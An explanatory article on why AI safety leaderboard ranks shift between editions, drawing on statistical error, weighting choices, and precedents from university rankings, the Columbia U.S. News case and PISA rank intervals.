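# Rank instability and revision in AI model safety leaderboards

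## How a safety ranking is made and why it can change

An AI safety leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, or the companies that make them, by a safety score. Its operators update it as new models appear. Most of the models are large language models, which are programs that answer written requests in text. Many of the scores come from tests in which researchers send each model requests it should refuse, such as for help writing malware, and count how often it helps anyway. The model that helps least often ranks first.

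A safety ranking is less exact than it looks. It gives nearly every model its own place, but a model can move up or down several places between two editions even though nobody has changed it. Publishers of university and country rankings have struggled with the same problem for decades.

### From a prompt to a rank

HarmBench is a set of 400 test requests, or prompts, in seven categories that run from cybercrime and chemical weapons to copyright violations. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used a typical procedure to test six models on it. Each model answered each prompt once. Another AI model, the judge, then followed written instructions to label each answer harmful or not harmful. An answer counted as harmful if it gave specific information that someone could act on. A model's harmful-response rate is the share of its answers labeled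 harmful, and sorting the six rates from lowest to highest gives the ranks.

The scorer consists of the judge and its instructions, rubric, scale and cut-off. The evaluation protocol includes the scorer and everything else used to produce a model's score, including the prompts, the settings and the rule for combining results. For example, Microsoft runs a safety leaderboard on HarmBench prompts for customers who pick models from its Foundry catalogue. It sends the prompts directly, without the disguises attackers use to get past a refusal, and turns off its own content filters. The resulting rate describes the model alone, so a customer who runs the model with the filters on is using a different system from the one tested.

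*Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) presents the platform's leaderboard as a tool for developers, compliance teams and governance staff, especially in fields such as healthcare and finance. They can look up the safest models, or set a safety threshold and choose the best performer that meets it. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes safety scores also being used as evidence by developers in system cards for new models, by auditors advising on deployment, and in regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed combining safety benchmarks with measures of capability to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

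Some safety comparisons already have regulatory consequences. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to publish, where necessary, a summary of their safety report on a model, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

It is harder to establish how much weight readers give to a rank. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards generally and found deep distrust of the rankings, though interviewees still used them as rough guides. Seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. This was a small group of academics, and a compliance officer who has to justify a choice in writing may rely more on a published ranking.

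### Six reasons for a changed rank

If a model falls from third in spring to fifth in autumn, one possible reason is chance. The 400 prompts are only a sample of all possible harmful requests, and models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt one day and comply with it the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt five times at each of several settings of randomness. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the prompts got different verdicts across the five runs at the lowest setting, and 13% to 24% did at the highest. Some of this variation came from the judge rather than the models. Flips in opposite directions also cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so a model's overall rate moves far less than these percentages might suggest.

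The operators may also have changed the evaluation protocol. HarmBench scores, for example, come from at least two protocols. In the original, as Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page explains, researchers wrap the requests in 16 attack methods and use a purpose-built classifier to judge the responses. The leaderboard HELM Safety, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, sends the requests without these attacks and uses a different classifier. Harsher prompts tend to lower every model's safety score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that on another benchmark, AILuminate, safety fell for all the tested models when the prompts became adversarial. An equal drop for every model would leave the ranking unchanged, but ranks change when models react differently to the new protocol. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that this happens mostly in the middle of the table, while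 the safest and least safe models tend to keep their positions.

When a leaderboard combines several tests into one number, called a composite index, the ranking also depends on how much weight each test gets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces HELM Safety results from October 2025 as evidence for grading companies. It lists an average of 0.91 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Weighting the five component scores equally gives 0.914 for Gemini and 0.906 for Llama, which puts Gemini narrowly ahead. But Llama did slightly better on two of the five tests, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, and giving those two tests three times the weight of the others would put Llama ahead.

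A model's rank can change even when no scores do. It falls when a higher-ranked model is added and rises when one is removed. Adding a model can also reverse the order of two existing models if scores depend on which other models are in the table, as with ratings computed from head-to-head votes, but not if each model is scored separately, as with harmful-response rates.

A rank can also change because the developer retrained the model or added safeguards, which is what most readers assume has happened. The name in the table is a poor guide to such changes because, as the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* points out, one model can exist in many versions with different fine-tuning, tools and protections. Lastly, the leaderboard's operators may have corrected an error. If a script had been counting empty replies as refusals, fixing it would suddenly make some models look less safe,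 but the new scores would be the correct ones.

Readers cannot detect any of the six causes of a rank change from a single edition of the table. Comparing it with the previous edition shows which models were added or removed. Readers can detect new weights only if the operators publish the component scores, which let them recalculate the totals. If the operators publish the number of prompts, readers can at least work out how large a change chance could plausibly produce. A new protocol, a real change in the model and a corrected error all appear as a different score beside the same name, so telling them apart takes a version number, a change log, or a fresh run of the old protocol on the new model.

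### How much chance there is in a rate

The standard error of a rate measures how far it would typically stray from its long-run value if someone repeated the test with a new sample. For a harmful-response rate $p$ from $n$ prompts, with one answer to each, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two models each answer 400 prompts and give 20 and 28 harmful answers, their rates are 5% and 7%, with standard errors of about 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squares of those errors, or about 1.7 points. The observed gap of 2 points is only 1.2 times that. Two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 23% of the time. For a 2-point gap to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, each model would have to answer nearly 1,100 prompts.

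Rates near 50% are noisier still, with a standard error of 2.5 points on 400 prompts. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, a 2-point gap in accuracy is often within the noise even on benchmarks of a few thousand items.

The calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but both models normally face the same prompts, so it matters which prompts each one failed. If the other model also failed on all 20 prompts where the safer model gave harmful answers, the models differ on only 8 prompts, all in the safer model's favour, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If they never failed on the same prompt, they differ on 48 prompts, split 28 to 20, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 31% of the time. The published rates are 5% and 7% in both cases, so a reader needs the verdicts for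 each prompt to know which case applies.

The right confidence interval also depends on what the reader wants to generalise to. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The formula above suits the wider universe. Its intervals are too wide for the fixed questions, because the questions stay the same and only the answers vary. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not in general.

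This choice can determine whether the data support a ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models on MMLU, a knowledge test in 57 subjects, using 100 prompt wordings. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, each model had one clear rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranks overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. The average scores were identical in both analyses. HarmBench has only seven categories, compared with MMLU's 57 subjects, so it provides much less evidence for extending its ranking to kinds of harm outside the test.

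Running the same prompts again reduces only part of the uncertainty in a score. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, splits a score's standard error into variation between tasks and variation between repeated runs of one task. More runs shrink only the second part. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, publishes one interval for repeated runs of the same tasks and another for a different set of tasks, and shows the latter on its leaderboard.

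### Measuring how far two orders agree

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same models pair by pair. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same model ahead, and disagrees if they do not. With $M$ models and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{M(M-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of pairs of models they put in the same order, subtracting the number they put in opposite orders, and dividing by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for reversed ones. Six models form 15 pairs. If two adjacent models swap places, 14 pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 13/15, or 0.87. If the first and last models swap places, nine pairs disagree and tau drops to -0.2.

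Tau gives a swap at the top of a ranking the same weight as a swap in the middle, so a ranking of six models can still have a high tau of 0.87 at every edition even if the top two models swap places each time. The same tau also represents more reversed pairs in a longer list. Zhang found an average tau of 0.89 among six models when only the judge's instructions changed, which is slightly less than one reversed pair in 15. *L2-Bench* reports the same value for nine models after adjusting for answer length, which is two reversed pairs in 36.

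### Why ranks jump, and why they need intervals of their own

The rates below come from one of the sets of judge instructions Zhang tried. The standard errors are calculated from the formula, with $n$ taken as 400.

| Rank | Model | Harmful-response rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 0.9 |
| 3 | Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 1.0 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 1.1 |
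| 5 | GLM-5 | 8.3% | 1.4 |
| 6 | DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 1.7 |

How far a few harmful answers move a model in a safety ranking depends on how close its count is to those of other models. Claude Sonnet 4-6 gave about 19 harmful answers, and with seven fewer it would have climbed from fourth to second. DeepSeek V3 gave about 53, and with 19 fewer it would still have been last.

A confidence interval for a model's score is not an interval for its rank. The usual 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4-6 runs from 2.7% to 6.9% and depends only on that model's answers. Its true rank, in the definition that Neuhof and Benjamini use, is one plus the number of models that are truly better, so it also depends on the other five models' rates, which have their own errors. Moving Claude Sonnet 4-6 along its interval while holding the other rates fixed puts it between second and fourth, but this ignores those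 errors.

Fifth place is also possible. The interval for GLM-5 runs from 5.6% to 11.0% and overlaps with that of Claude Sonnet 4-6, but two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If the two sets of answers are independent, the difference between these models is just significant at the 5% level in a direct test. However, a rank depends on five such comparisons, each of which could give a false positive, and after a standard correction for this the difference is no longer significant. The rank range, the set of ranks that the data cannot rule out, is therefore second to fifth.

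Leaderboards that show uncertainty usually show it for scores rather than ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives the example of TabArena, which compares 44 models on tabular data and prints an interval for each model's rating but none for its rank. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also marks a top tier, which includes every model whose score lies above the lower end of the leader's interval. This is closer to what someone choosing a model wants to know, but it ignores the noise in the other models' scores, so the tier can be too small.

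## University rankings: how positions move when the method changes

More data makes a score more precise, but someone still has to choose which measures a ranking combines and how much each counts. University rankings show how much those choices matter. Two of the best-known publishers released the scores behind their tables, so outsiders could recalculate the rankings using dozens of other methods and see which universities moved.

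### Two recipes

Shanghai Jiao Tong University first published its Academic Ranking of World Universities in 2003, to see how far China's best universities trailed the world's leaders. The Times Higher Education Supplement, a British weekly, published its own table in 2004. Both soon became politically influential. France's president, for example, wanted French universities to consolidate so that they would climb the Shanghai table.

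In *Higher Education Rankings*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Saisana and D'Hombres (2008) describe the methods used in the 2007 editions of the rankings.

| Shanghai indicator | Weight | Times Higher indicator | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 10% | Opinions of 5,101 academics | 40% |
| Staff with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 20% | Opinions of recruiters | 10% |
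| Highly cited researchers | 20% | Citations per member of staff | 20% |
| Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | Ratio of staff to students | 20% |
| Articles in two large citation indexes | 20% | Share of international staff | 5% |
| The other five, relative to staff numbers | 10% | Share of international students | 5% |

Medals, percentages and survey votes come in different units, so each publisher put them on a common scale, a step called normalisation. Shanghai gave the best university on each indicator a score of 100 and scored the others as a percentage of the best university's result. In 2007 Times Higher calculated how many standard deviations each university was from the average, then rescaled the results so that the best university scored 100. Both publishers then multiplied each indicator score by its weight and added up the results.

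Saisana and D'Hombres compared the 88 universities that ranked in both Shanghai's top 100 and Times Higher's top 200, renumbering them from 1 to 88. Seven universities made the top ten in both. Further down, the École Normale Supérieure in Paris came 25th in one table and 77th in the other, while Washington University in St. Louis came 84th in the first and 27th in the second.

### The weight at which two universities change places

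Suppose that university A scores 90 for research and 60 for teaching, and university B scores 70 and 85. If research has weight $w$ and teaching has the rest, their totals are equal when

$$90w + 60(1-w) = 70w + 85(1-w)$$

This simplifies to $20w = 25(1-w)$, so $w = 25/45$, or about 0.56. With 60% on research, A leads by 78 to 76. With an even split, B leads by 77.5 to 75. Both weightings are easy to defend, and nothing about either university has changed. In general, if A leads by $g_1$ on the first indicator and B leads by $g_2$ on the second, the order flips at

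$$w^* = \frac{g_2}{g_1+g_2}$$

If A leads on both indicators, no weighting can put B ahead. The same calculation works for an AI safety index with two components.

Normalisation can also reverse the order. If the publisher compressed the teaching scale so that B's lead shrank from 25 points to 15, the flip would come at $15/35$, or 0.43, and A would win under an even split. A weight is therefore a rate of exchange between two scales, and readers are wrong to take it as a measure of importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, weighting each equally. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for seven-ninths of the variance in the totals. The same researchers checked the real Times Higher table in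 their slides *Fallacies of rankings and ratings* (2013). They found that the staff-to-student ratio had about half the influence that its 20% weight suggested, while the two opinion surveys had more than 60% of the influence, against a stated 50%.

More indicators create more ways to change the order of a ranking. Dasdan, Van Lare and Zivaljevic (2020), in *How Reliable are University Rankings?*, ranked about 600 American universities on 11 indicators from a 1995 dataset, then had a program search for weights that would put a chosen university first. It succeeded for several universities, but not all, even after the researchers ruled out lopsided weights. This kind of search shows that a different winner is possible, but it doesn't measure how far universities move under methods a publisher might actually choose, which Saisana and D'Hombres tested.

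### Seventy versions of each ranking

They varied three choices at once. They kept all six indicators or dropped one, which gave seven sets. They took weights from four sources: the publisher's weights, equal weights, factor analysis (which derives weights from how the indicators vary together), and data envelopment analysis (which gives each university the weights that favour it most). They combined the indicators by adding, by multiplying, or by a Borda count, which uses only the universities' order on each indicator.

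A high score makes up for a low one less when scores are multiplied than when they are added. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30.

Data envelopment analysis could be combined only with addition, so 28 scenarios used addition and 42 used the other two rules, for a total of 70 per ranking. Normalisation stayed fixed because the published scores were already scaled.

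For each university, Saisana and D'Hombres took the range that covered 90% of its simulated ranks. They called a university's rank highly sensitive to the method if this range spanned at least 22 positions, a quarter of the table. That was true of 52 of the 88 universities in the Shanghai ranking and 59 in Times Higher. Only 31 universities in the Shanghai ranking and 10 in Times Higher had ranges of 13 positions or fewer. Basel, 68th in Times Higher, ranged from 25th to 83rd, and MIT, tenth in the same table, ranged from second to 25th.

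Positions at the very top were much more stable. Harvard was in the top five in all 70 versions of both rankings, and the other four universities in Shanghai's top five stayed there in more than 80% of versions.

A single choice of method can produce a wide range of ranks, as it seems to have done for the University of Michigan at Ann Arbor. Michigan was 20th in the Shanghai table, but its simulated ranks ran from 11th to 70th. They fell into two clusters, with 63% between 11th and 30th and another 20% between 66th and 70th. The most likely cause of the second cluster is multiplying scores, which sharply lowers the overall score when one of them is near zero. Some of the 88 universities scored almost nothing for Nobel and Fields winners on their staff.

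The Shanghai ranking was less sensitive to weights than the Times Higher ranking because its indicators mostly agree with each other. Universities with many highly cited researchers also tend to publish a lot in *Nature* and *Science* (the correlation is 0.88), so it hardly matters which indicator counts for more. Giving all six indicators equal weight moved half the universities by no more than two places. In Times Higher, where several indicators were almost unrelated, the same change moved half of them by up to six places, and the most affected tenth by 17 or more. But indicators can also agree because they leave out the same things, and Shanghai's mostly measure research and favour the natural sciences.

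The 90% here is a share of scenarios, so it depends on which scenarios the researchers included. It is not a confidence level, like the one used for rank intervals in the PISA school tests. Times Higher could fairly object that a version without its survey of academics, which carried 40% of the weight, is a different ranking. Publishers also wouldn't normally give each university its own weights. Leaving out the extreme versions would narrow many of the ranges, but equal weights are hardly extreme and still moved some universities a long way.

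The ranges may also be too narrow, partly because the researchers took the underlying data as given. Wonkhe, a British higher-education site, describes an analysis of 155 universities in which relying on a single source of publication data could radically change their apparent ranks. The top universities again moved least, and those in non-English-speaking countries were much more likely to see large shifts.

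Merging the two rankings did not make positions stable. When Saisana and d'Hombres combined all 12 indicators into one index and ran 130 scenarios, the ranks of 50 of the 88 universities were still highly sensitive to the method. The journal version, *Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011), covered many more universities, using the 2008 tables. The published rank fell outside the 99% interval from the simulations for 54 of 503 universities in the Shanghai ranking and 250 of 400 in Times Higher. The University of California, San Francisco, 18th in Shanghai's table, could have ranked anywhere between sixth and 100th.

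Saisana and colleagues concluded that the rankings could not support claims about individual universities or countries. Comparisons between large regions, such as Europe and the United States, were more robust. That makes sense if the comparisons count each region's top universities, because when one university drops out of the top group, another from the same region often replaces it.

### Moves from one year to the next

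Positions can move a lot even when a publisher keeps the same method. Between 2007 and 2009, the standard deviation of year-to-year score changes in the Times Higher table was about 1.5 points in the top third and about 3.25 points lower down. Scores lower down were also close together, with 3.5 points separating 84th place from 100th in 2007.

Copenhagen's score for its staff-to-student ratio rose from 51 in 2007 to 100 in 2008 and stayed there. The indicator had a weight of 20%, so the rise added 9.8 points to the university's overall score. Copenhagen came 51st in 2009 and would have come 94th without those points. About 40 universities had abrupt changes on this indicator, while the rest barely moved. Staff and student numbers seldom change that fast, so a change in who counted as staff or as a student is a better explanation.

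Deliberate changes of method make these moves even harder to interpret. Adelaide rose 40 places in the Times Higher table between 2006 and 2007. In the same year, the publisher switched to another citation database, introduced the standard-deviation step and stopped academics from voting for their own universities. Saisana and D'Hombres asked whether Adelaide had improved or only the statistics had changed, which readers could not determine from the published tables.

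Times Higher made a much bigger change in 2010, when it replaced its opinion survey and raised the weight of citations from a fifth of the total to almost a third. According to ROARS's *Times Higher Education World University Rankings*, the publisher justified the larger weight by academics' confidence in citations as a sign of research quality. Alexandria University in Egypt surprisingly ranked 147th in the world in the new table, and the magazine's editor congratulated it on an "impressive achievement".

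Times Higher introduced a new survey and new weights at the same time, so a university that rose or fell between 2009 and 2010 could not tell why. Times Higher could have shown the reason by also scoring the 2010 data with the 2009 method. Hearn and Robson (2011) complained in *Irrational numbers* that the same institutions now ranked very differently in the Times Higher, Shanghai and QS tables. QS is the consultancy that had run the surveys for Times Higher's old ranking.

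### Columbia: second, unranked, then 18th

U.S. News & World Report has ranked American colleges since the 1980s. Columbia University entered the ranking at 18th in 1988 and reached second place, tied with Harvard and MIT, in the 2022 edition. Universities collect most of the data themselves. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, wondered how the university had climbed so far, and in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022) he checked several of its figures against public records.

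Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, the highest figure among the top 100 universities. Thaddeus compiled enrolments from the university's own online directory of classes. He could not see which graduate-level classes had undergraduates in them, so he calculated the share twice. He got 62.7% assuming that none did, and 66.9% assuming that all did except those closed to undergraduates. The two results differed by about four percentage points, and both were more than 15 points below Columbia's figure.

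Other errors favoured Columbia too. Columbia reported that 100% of its full-time faculty had a doctorate or another degree that is the highest in their field, but Thaddeus found that the share could be at most about 96%. It reported 173 part-time faculty outside medicine to U.S. News and 1,662 to the federal government.

U.S. News asked Columbia in March 2022 to substantiate its data. At the end of June the provost announced, in *Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey* (2022), that the university would submit no data that year while it reviewed its figures. U.S. News removed Columbia's rank in July, The Independent reported. It had done the same to the University of California, Berkeley, in its 2019 edition over misreported alumni donations, according to BestColleges' *Columbia Loses No. 2 Spot in College Ranking*. In September Boyce conceded,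 in a statement carried by KTVZ, that Columbia had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for its figures on class size and terminal degrees. Days later U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th in its new edition.

Columbia sent no data for the edition in which it fell 16 places. U.S. News also ranks colleges that send none, as TaxProf Blog's *Columbia's US News Ranking Plummets From 2 to 18* (2022) notes, so the two ranks are based on different evidence, and the fall does not measure the effect of the wrong figures. To measure that effect, U.S. News would have had to recalculate the 2022 edition with the correct figures. Outsiders could not do this because the publisher keeps some of its weights secret, including those for the five bands in the class-size measure. Thaddeus himself called it ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was now the 18th-best university in the country.

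In September 2023, U.S. News dropped several measures from its formula, including class size and terminal degrees, on which Columbia had admitted errors, and alumni giving, over which Berkeley had lost its rank. It also gave more weight to how well universities serve students from poorer families. Dropping self-reported figures removes some opportunities to misreport. But a university's change in rank between the 2023 and 2024 editions combines the effects of changes at the university and changes in what the ranking measures.

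Columbia has since left the U.S. News ranking. It now publishes the standard data sheets that most of its peers already issued, which outsiders can check. In 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students who said it had submitted false data to improve its rank (Reuters, *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit over US News*, 2025). If all roughly 22,000 former students covered by the deal applied, each would receive about $273 (TaxProf Blog, *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data*, 2025).

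### What the publishers can say for themselves

Rankings give applicants a quick way to compare hundreds of institutions, a benefit Inside Higher Ed acknowledges in an otherwise sceptical column. Publishers can also point to stability. Fortune's *U.S. News college rankings 2022* (2021) reports the publisher's statement that no university in the top 50 had moved more than three places that year. But that edition ranked Columbia second, and stability doesn't show that a rank is accurate, since a rank can also stay stable because the same wrong figure or arbitrary weight is used every year.

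Saisana and D'Hombres compared each university's published rank with the median of its 70 simulated ranks. The two were more than 13 places apart for only ten universities in Times Higher and six in the Shanghai ranking. The published ranks were therefore roughly in the middle of what other methods would have produced, and the researchers saw no sign of deliberate bias. A student can reasonably use either table to tell the top of the 88 universities from the bottom, but it makes little sense to choose the 35th over the 45th because of its rank.

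Several critics would replace individual places with groups. Hearn and Robson suggested bands, and *University rankings* (2018) proposed a method that produces groupings. A manuscript discussed in PeerJ's *Review History* recommended groups of 25 or 50 below 50th place. The Shanghai ranking already used bands below 100th place, but the simulations suggest that they should start higher, since the ranking's first highly sensitive place was 20th. Even with bands, a trivial change in score can move a university just above a cutoff into the band below.

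Saisana and D'Hombres avoided such edges by reporting the share of scenarios in which each university fell within each group of five places. In their Times Higher table, Yale was in the top five in 36% of scenarios and between sixth and tenth in the other 64%. Basel's results were so spread out that no group of five places contained more than 14% of them.

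## PISA: from test scores to a range of possible ranks

Saisana and D'Hombres took each university's data as given and varied the method. In international school tests, the organisers agree on the method, with one test and one scale, but the data are uncertain. They test only a sample of pupils, so each country's score and rank are estimates.

The best-known of these tests is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run since 2000. It covers science, reading and mathematics. In 2025 more than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took it, representing about 33 million 15-year-olds. The OECD's secretary-general, Cormann (2026), compared the procedure to an opinion poll in his speech *International launch of PISA 2025*.

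### Small gaps between countries

In England the organisers sampled schools first and then up to 40 pupils in each, according to the *PISA 2025 national report for England*. The final sample was 5,619 pupils from 183 schools. Individual pupils' scores have a standard deviation of about 99 points, so if the organisers had picked that many pupils at random from the whole country, the standard error of the average would have been about 1.3 points. Sampling by school makes the standard error larger, because pupils at the same school tend to get similar scores. National averages usually have standard errors of two or three points.

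That error is small compared with the 280 points between the top and bottom countries, but large compared with the gaps in the middle of the table. In science, only 25 points separate Ireland in 15th place from the Slovak Republic in 34th. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), the OECD's short guide to the results, gives each country a single rank and the number of places it has moved since 2022. Latvia lost 25 points and fell 18 places. Singapore, with a larger gap below it, could have lost 18 points and still come second.

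Some countries changed rank even though their scores barely moved. Belgium lost one point and rose three places, while Bulgaria fell ten places with the same score. Other countries' scores had changed, and so had the list of participants. The national report for England warns readers about the rank order for this reason, and because repeating the test would probably produce a different order.

### What the OECD reports

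The OECD has also calculated a range of ranks for each country since 2003. It uses each country's average score and standard error to simulate 10,000 sets of scores that the test might have produced. It then ranks the countries in each set and counts how often each country takes each place. To form a country's range, the OECD adds places in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 9,500 of the simulations.

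These ranges are easy to miss. For PISA 2025, the OECD's figure showing the science ranges is available only online, while the single ranks appear in the short guide. Some countries use ranges in their own reporting. Lithuania's national agency gave the country's place in science as 20th to 29th of 91, The Northern Voices reported.

Readers can check that range against a table in the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. For each country, it lists the others whose averages are not significantly different. Nineteen countries did significantly better than Lithuania, and another nine cannot be told apart from it. Lithuania is therefore 20th at best, and 29th if all nine are really ahead of it. The same count gives these ranges for other countries:

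| Country | Science score | Single rank | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 527 | 6 | 5 | 84 | 6–7 |
| United Kingdom | 511 | 8 | 7 | 79 | 8–12 |
| Finland | 504 | 12 | 9 | 76 | 10–15 |
| United States | 502 | 13 | 7 | 70 | 8–21 |
| Türkiye | 494 | 19 | 13 | 70 | 14–21 |
| Belgium | 490 | 21 | 14 | 62 | 15–29 |
| Lithuania | 488 | 22 | 19 | 62 | 20–29 |
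| Latvia | 468 | 37 | 35 | 54 | 36–37 |

Finland and the United States are two points apart, but the United States' range of possible ranks is more than twice as wide because its average is less precise, so fewer countries are significantly above or below it. Türkiye has risen 15 places since 2022 with a gain of 18 points, which Schleicher lists among the real improvements. The United States rose three places with a gain of two points, which is well within the margin of error.

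National summaries do not always match the table. The *Summary of Estonia's PISA 2025 results* (2026) puts the country between first and third among OECD members in science. Japan did significantly better than Estonia in the OECD's comparisons, so by those comparisons Estonia could rank no higher than second.

### Schools and surgeons

The statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter made the classic argument for printing intervals in *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996). The British government had begun publishing each school's exam results, and newspapers were turning them into league tables.

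A school that admits strong pupils will get good results even if its teaching is ordinary. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter therefore adjusted A-level results, from exams usually taken at 18, for the grades the same pupils had earned at 16. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes schools harder to tell apart, because it removes the part of the gap between schools that came from admissions, while each school's result still rests on a limited number of pupils.

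They drew an interval around each school's adjusted result, choosing its length so that readers could compare two schools by eye. Ordinary 95% intervals are too long for this. If both results have a standard error of $s$, the difference between them is significant when it exceeds

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 2.8s$$

Bars that extend $1.4s$ on either side of each result stop overlapping at that point. Even these shorter bars overlapped for about two-thirds of all pairs of schools, so the data could not support the league table's order for most pairs.

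Rankings of hospitals and surgeons have the same problem, with the severity of patients' illnesses in place of pupils' earlier grades. Deaths are also rare, which makes the rates noisy. A heart surgeon who performs 150 operations a year with a true death rate of 3% can expect four or five deaths. Two deaths one year and seven the next would not be unusual, but the published rate would rise from 1.3% to 4.7%, enough to move the surgeon from near the top of many tables to near the bottom.

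Goldstein and Spiegelhalter wanted publishers to adjust comparisons between institutions for intake and show the uncertainty, rather than stop making comparisons. They warned that even a good adjustment could miss unmeasured differences.

### From pairwise tests to a rank range

The ranges in the table above can be too narrow because the OECD tests each pair of countries separately at the 5% level. That suits a reader comparing two countries chosen in advance, but Lithuania's range depends on 90 such tests. If all 91 countries were equally good, four or five of those tests would still show a significant difference by chance, on average, and each false result would cut a place off the range.

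Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm (2024), in *Inference for Ranks*, solve this by controlling the chance of making any mistake at all. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe the method and a software package that carries it out:

1. For each pair of countries, divide the difference in scores by the standard error of that difference.
2. Simulate the noise in all the scores together, as if there were no true differences, and record the largest standardised difference each time. The value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of simulations becomes the threshold.
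3. Accept that one country is better than another only if their standardised difference exceeds the threshold.
4. For each country, count the others shown to be better and the others shown to be worse.

If there are $p$ countries, and $B$ of them are shown to be better than country $j$ and $W$ to be worse, then the rank range for $j$ is

$$1 + B \;\le\; \text{rank of } j \;\le\; p - W$$

Country $j$'s best possible rank is $1 + B$, where $B$ is the number of countries shown to be better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of countries minus $W$, the number shown to be worse. If all the significant differences are real, at least $B$ countries are truly ahead of $j$ and at least $W$ are truly behind it, so its true rank must lie in this range. The threshold gives at least about a 95% chance that all these differences are real. The range holds whichever country is truly ahead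 in the pairs without a significant difference.

The choice of threshold can change whether two countries' scores count as different. In the 2018 mathematics test, Belgium scored 508.1 and Austria 498.9, with standard errors of 2.3 and 3.0. The gap of 9.1 points is 2.4 times its standard error, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96 for a single test. But ranking Belgium among the 37 OECD countries in the data takes 36 comparisons. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by 36, which raises the threshold to 3.2. The simulated threshold is somewhat lower because it accounts for Belgium's score being part of all 36 comparisons, but 2.4 is still below it.

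Chetverikov and colleagues applied the method to those 37 countries. The United Kingdom ranked 13th, with a 95% range from seventh to 23rd. By the formula, six countries were shown to be better than the UK and 14 worse, while the other 16 could have been better or worse. The range covers nearly half the table, even though the UK had tested thousands of pupils.

They also asked which countries could be in the top five. Japan, Korea, Estonia, the Netherlands and Poland had the five highest scores, but the 95% confidence set had 12 members, adding Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Slovenia, Sweden and Switzerland. The 95% is the confidence that the set includes all five of the true leaders, not the chance that each of the 12 is one of them.

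### A range for one country and ranges for all

The United Kingdom's range of seventh to 23rd is meant for a reader who chose to look at that country before seeing the results. Such a range has a 5% chance of missing the true rank. Someone who calculates 37 ranges this way, one for each country, can expect one or two to be wrong, without knowing which.

A publisher that prints ranges for the whole table needs a stronger guarantee, a 95% chance that all of them are right. The threshold then has to cover all 666 pairs of countries instead of the 36 that involve one country, so Bonferroni's correction would raise it from 3.2 to nearly 4. To limit this increase, the software sets aside the differences it has already established and tests the rest against a lower threshold.

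With ranges valid for all 37 countries at once, Germany could have ranked anywhere from seventh to 24th in mathematics. Even by this stricter standard, Colombia's range contained only 37th place, and Mexico and Chile had two possible places each.

The stronger guarantee is also the right one for a reader who notices a country because of its rank. A journalist who looks up the range for whichever country came first has used the results to choose the country, and the highest score is more likely than most to have been raised by luck. A range built for a country chosen beforehand does not account for this.

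### Why simulated ranks can mislead

An apparently simpler method, without statistical tests, is to simulate new scores around the published ones, rank the countries each time and keep the ranks that come up most often. This is a form of the bootstrap, and the OECD's own procedure is a version of it. It works well when countries' scores are far apart but can fail badly when they are close, because it treats the published gaps as the true ones.

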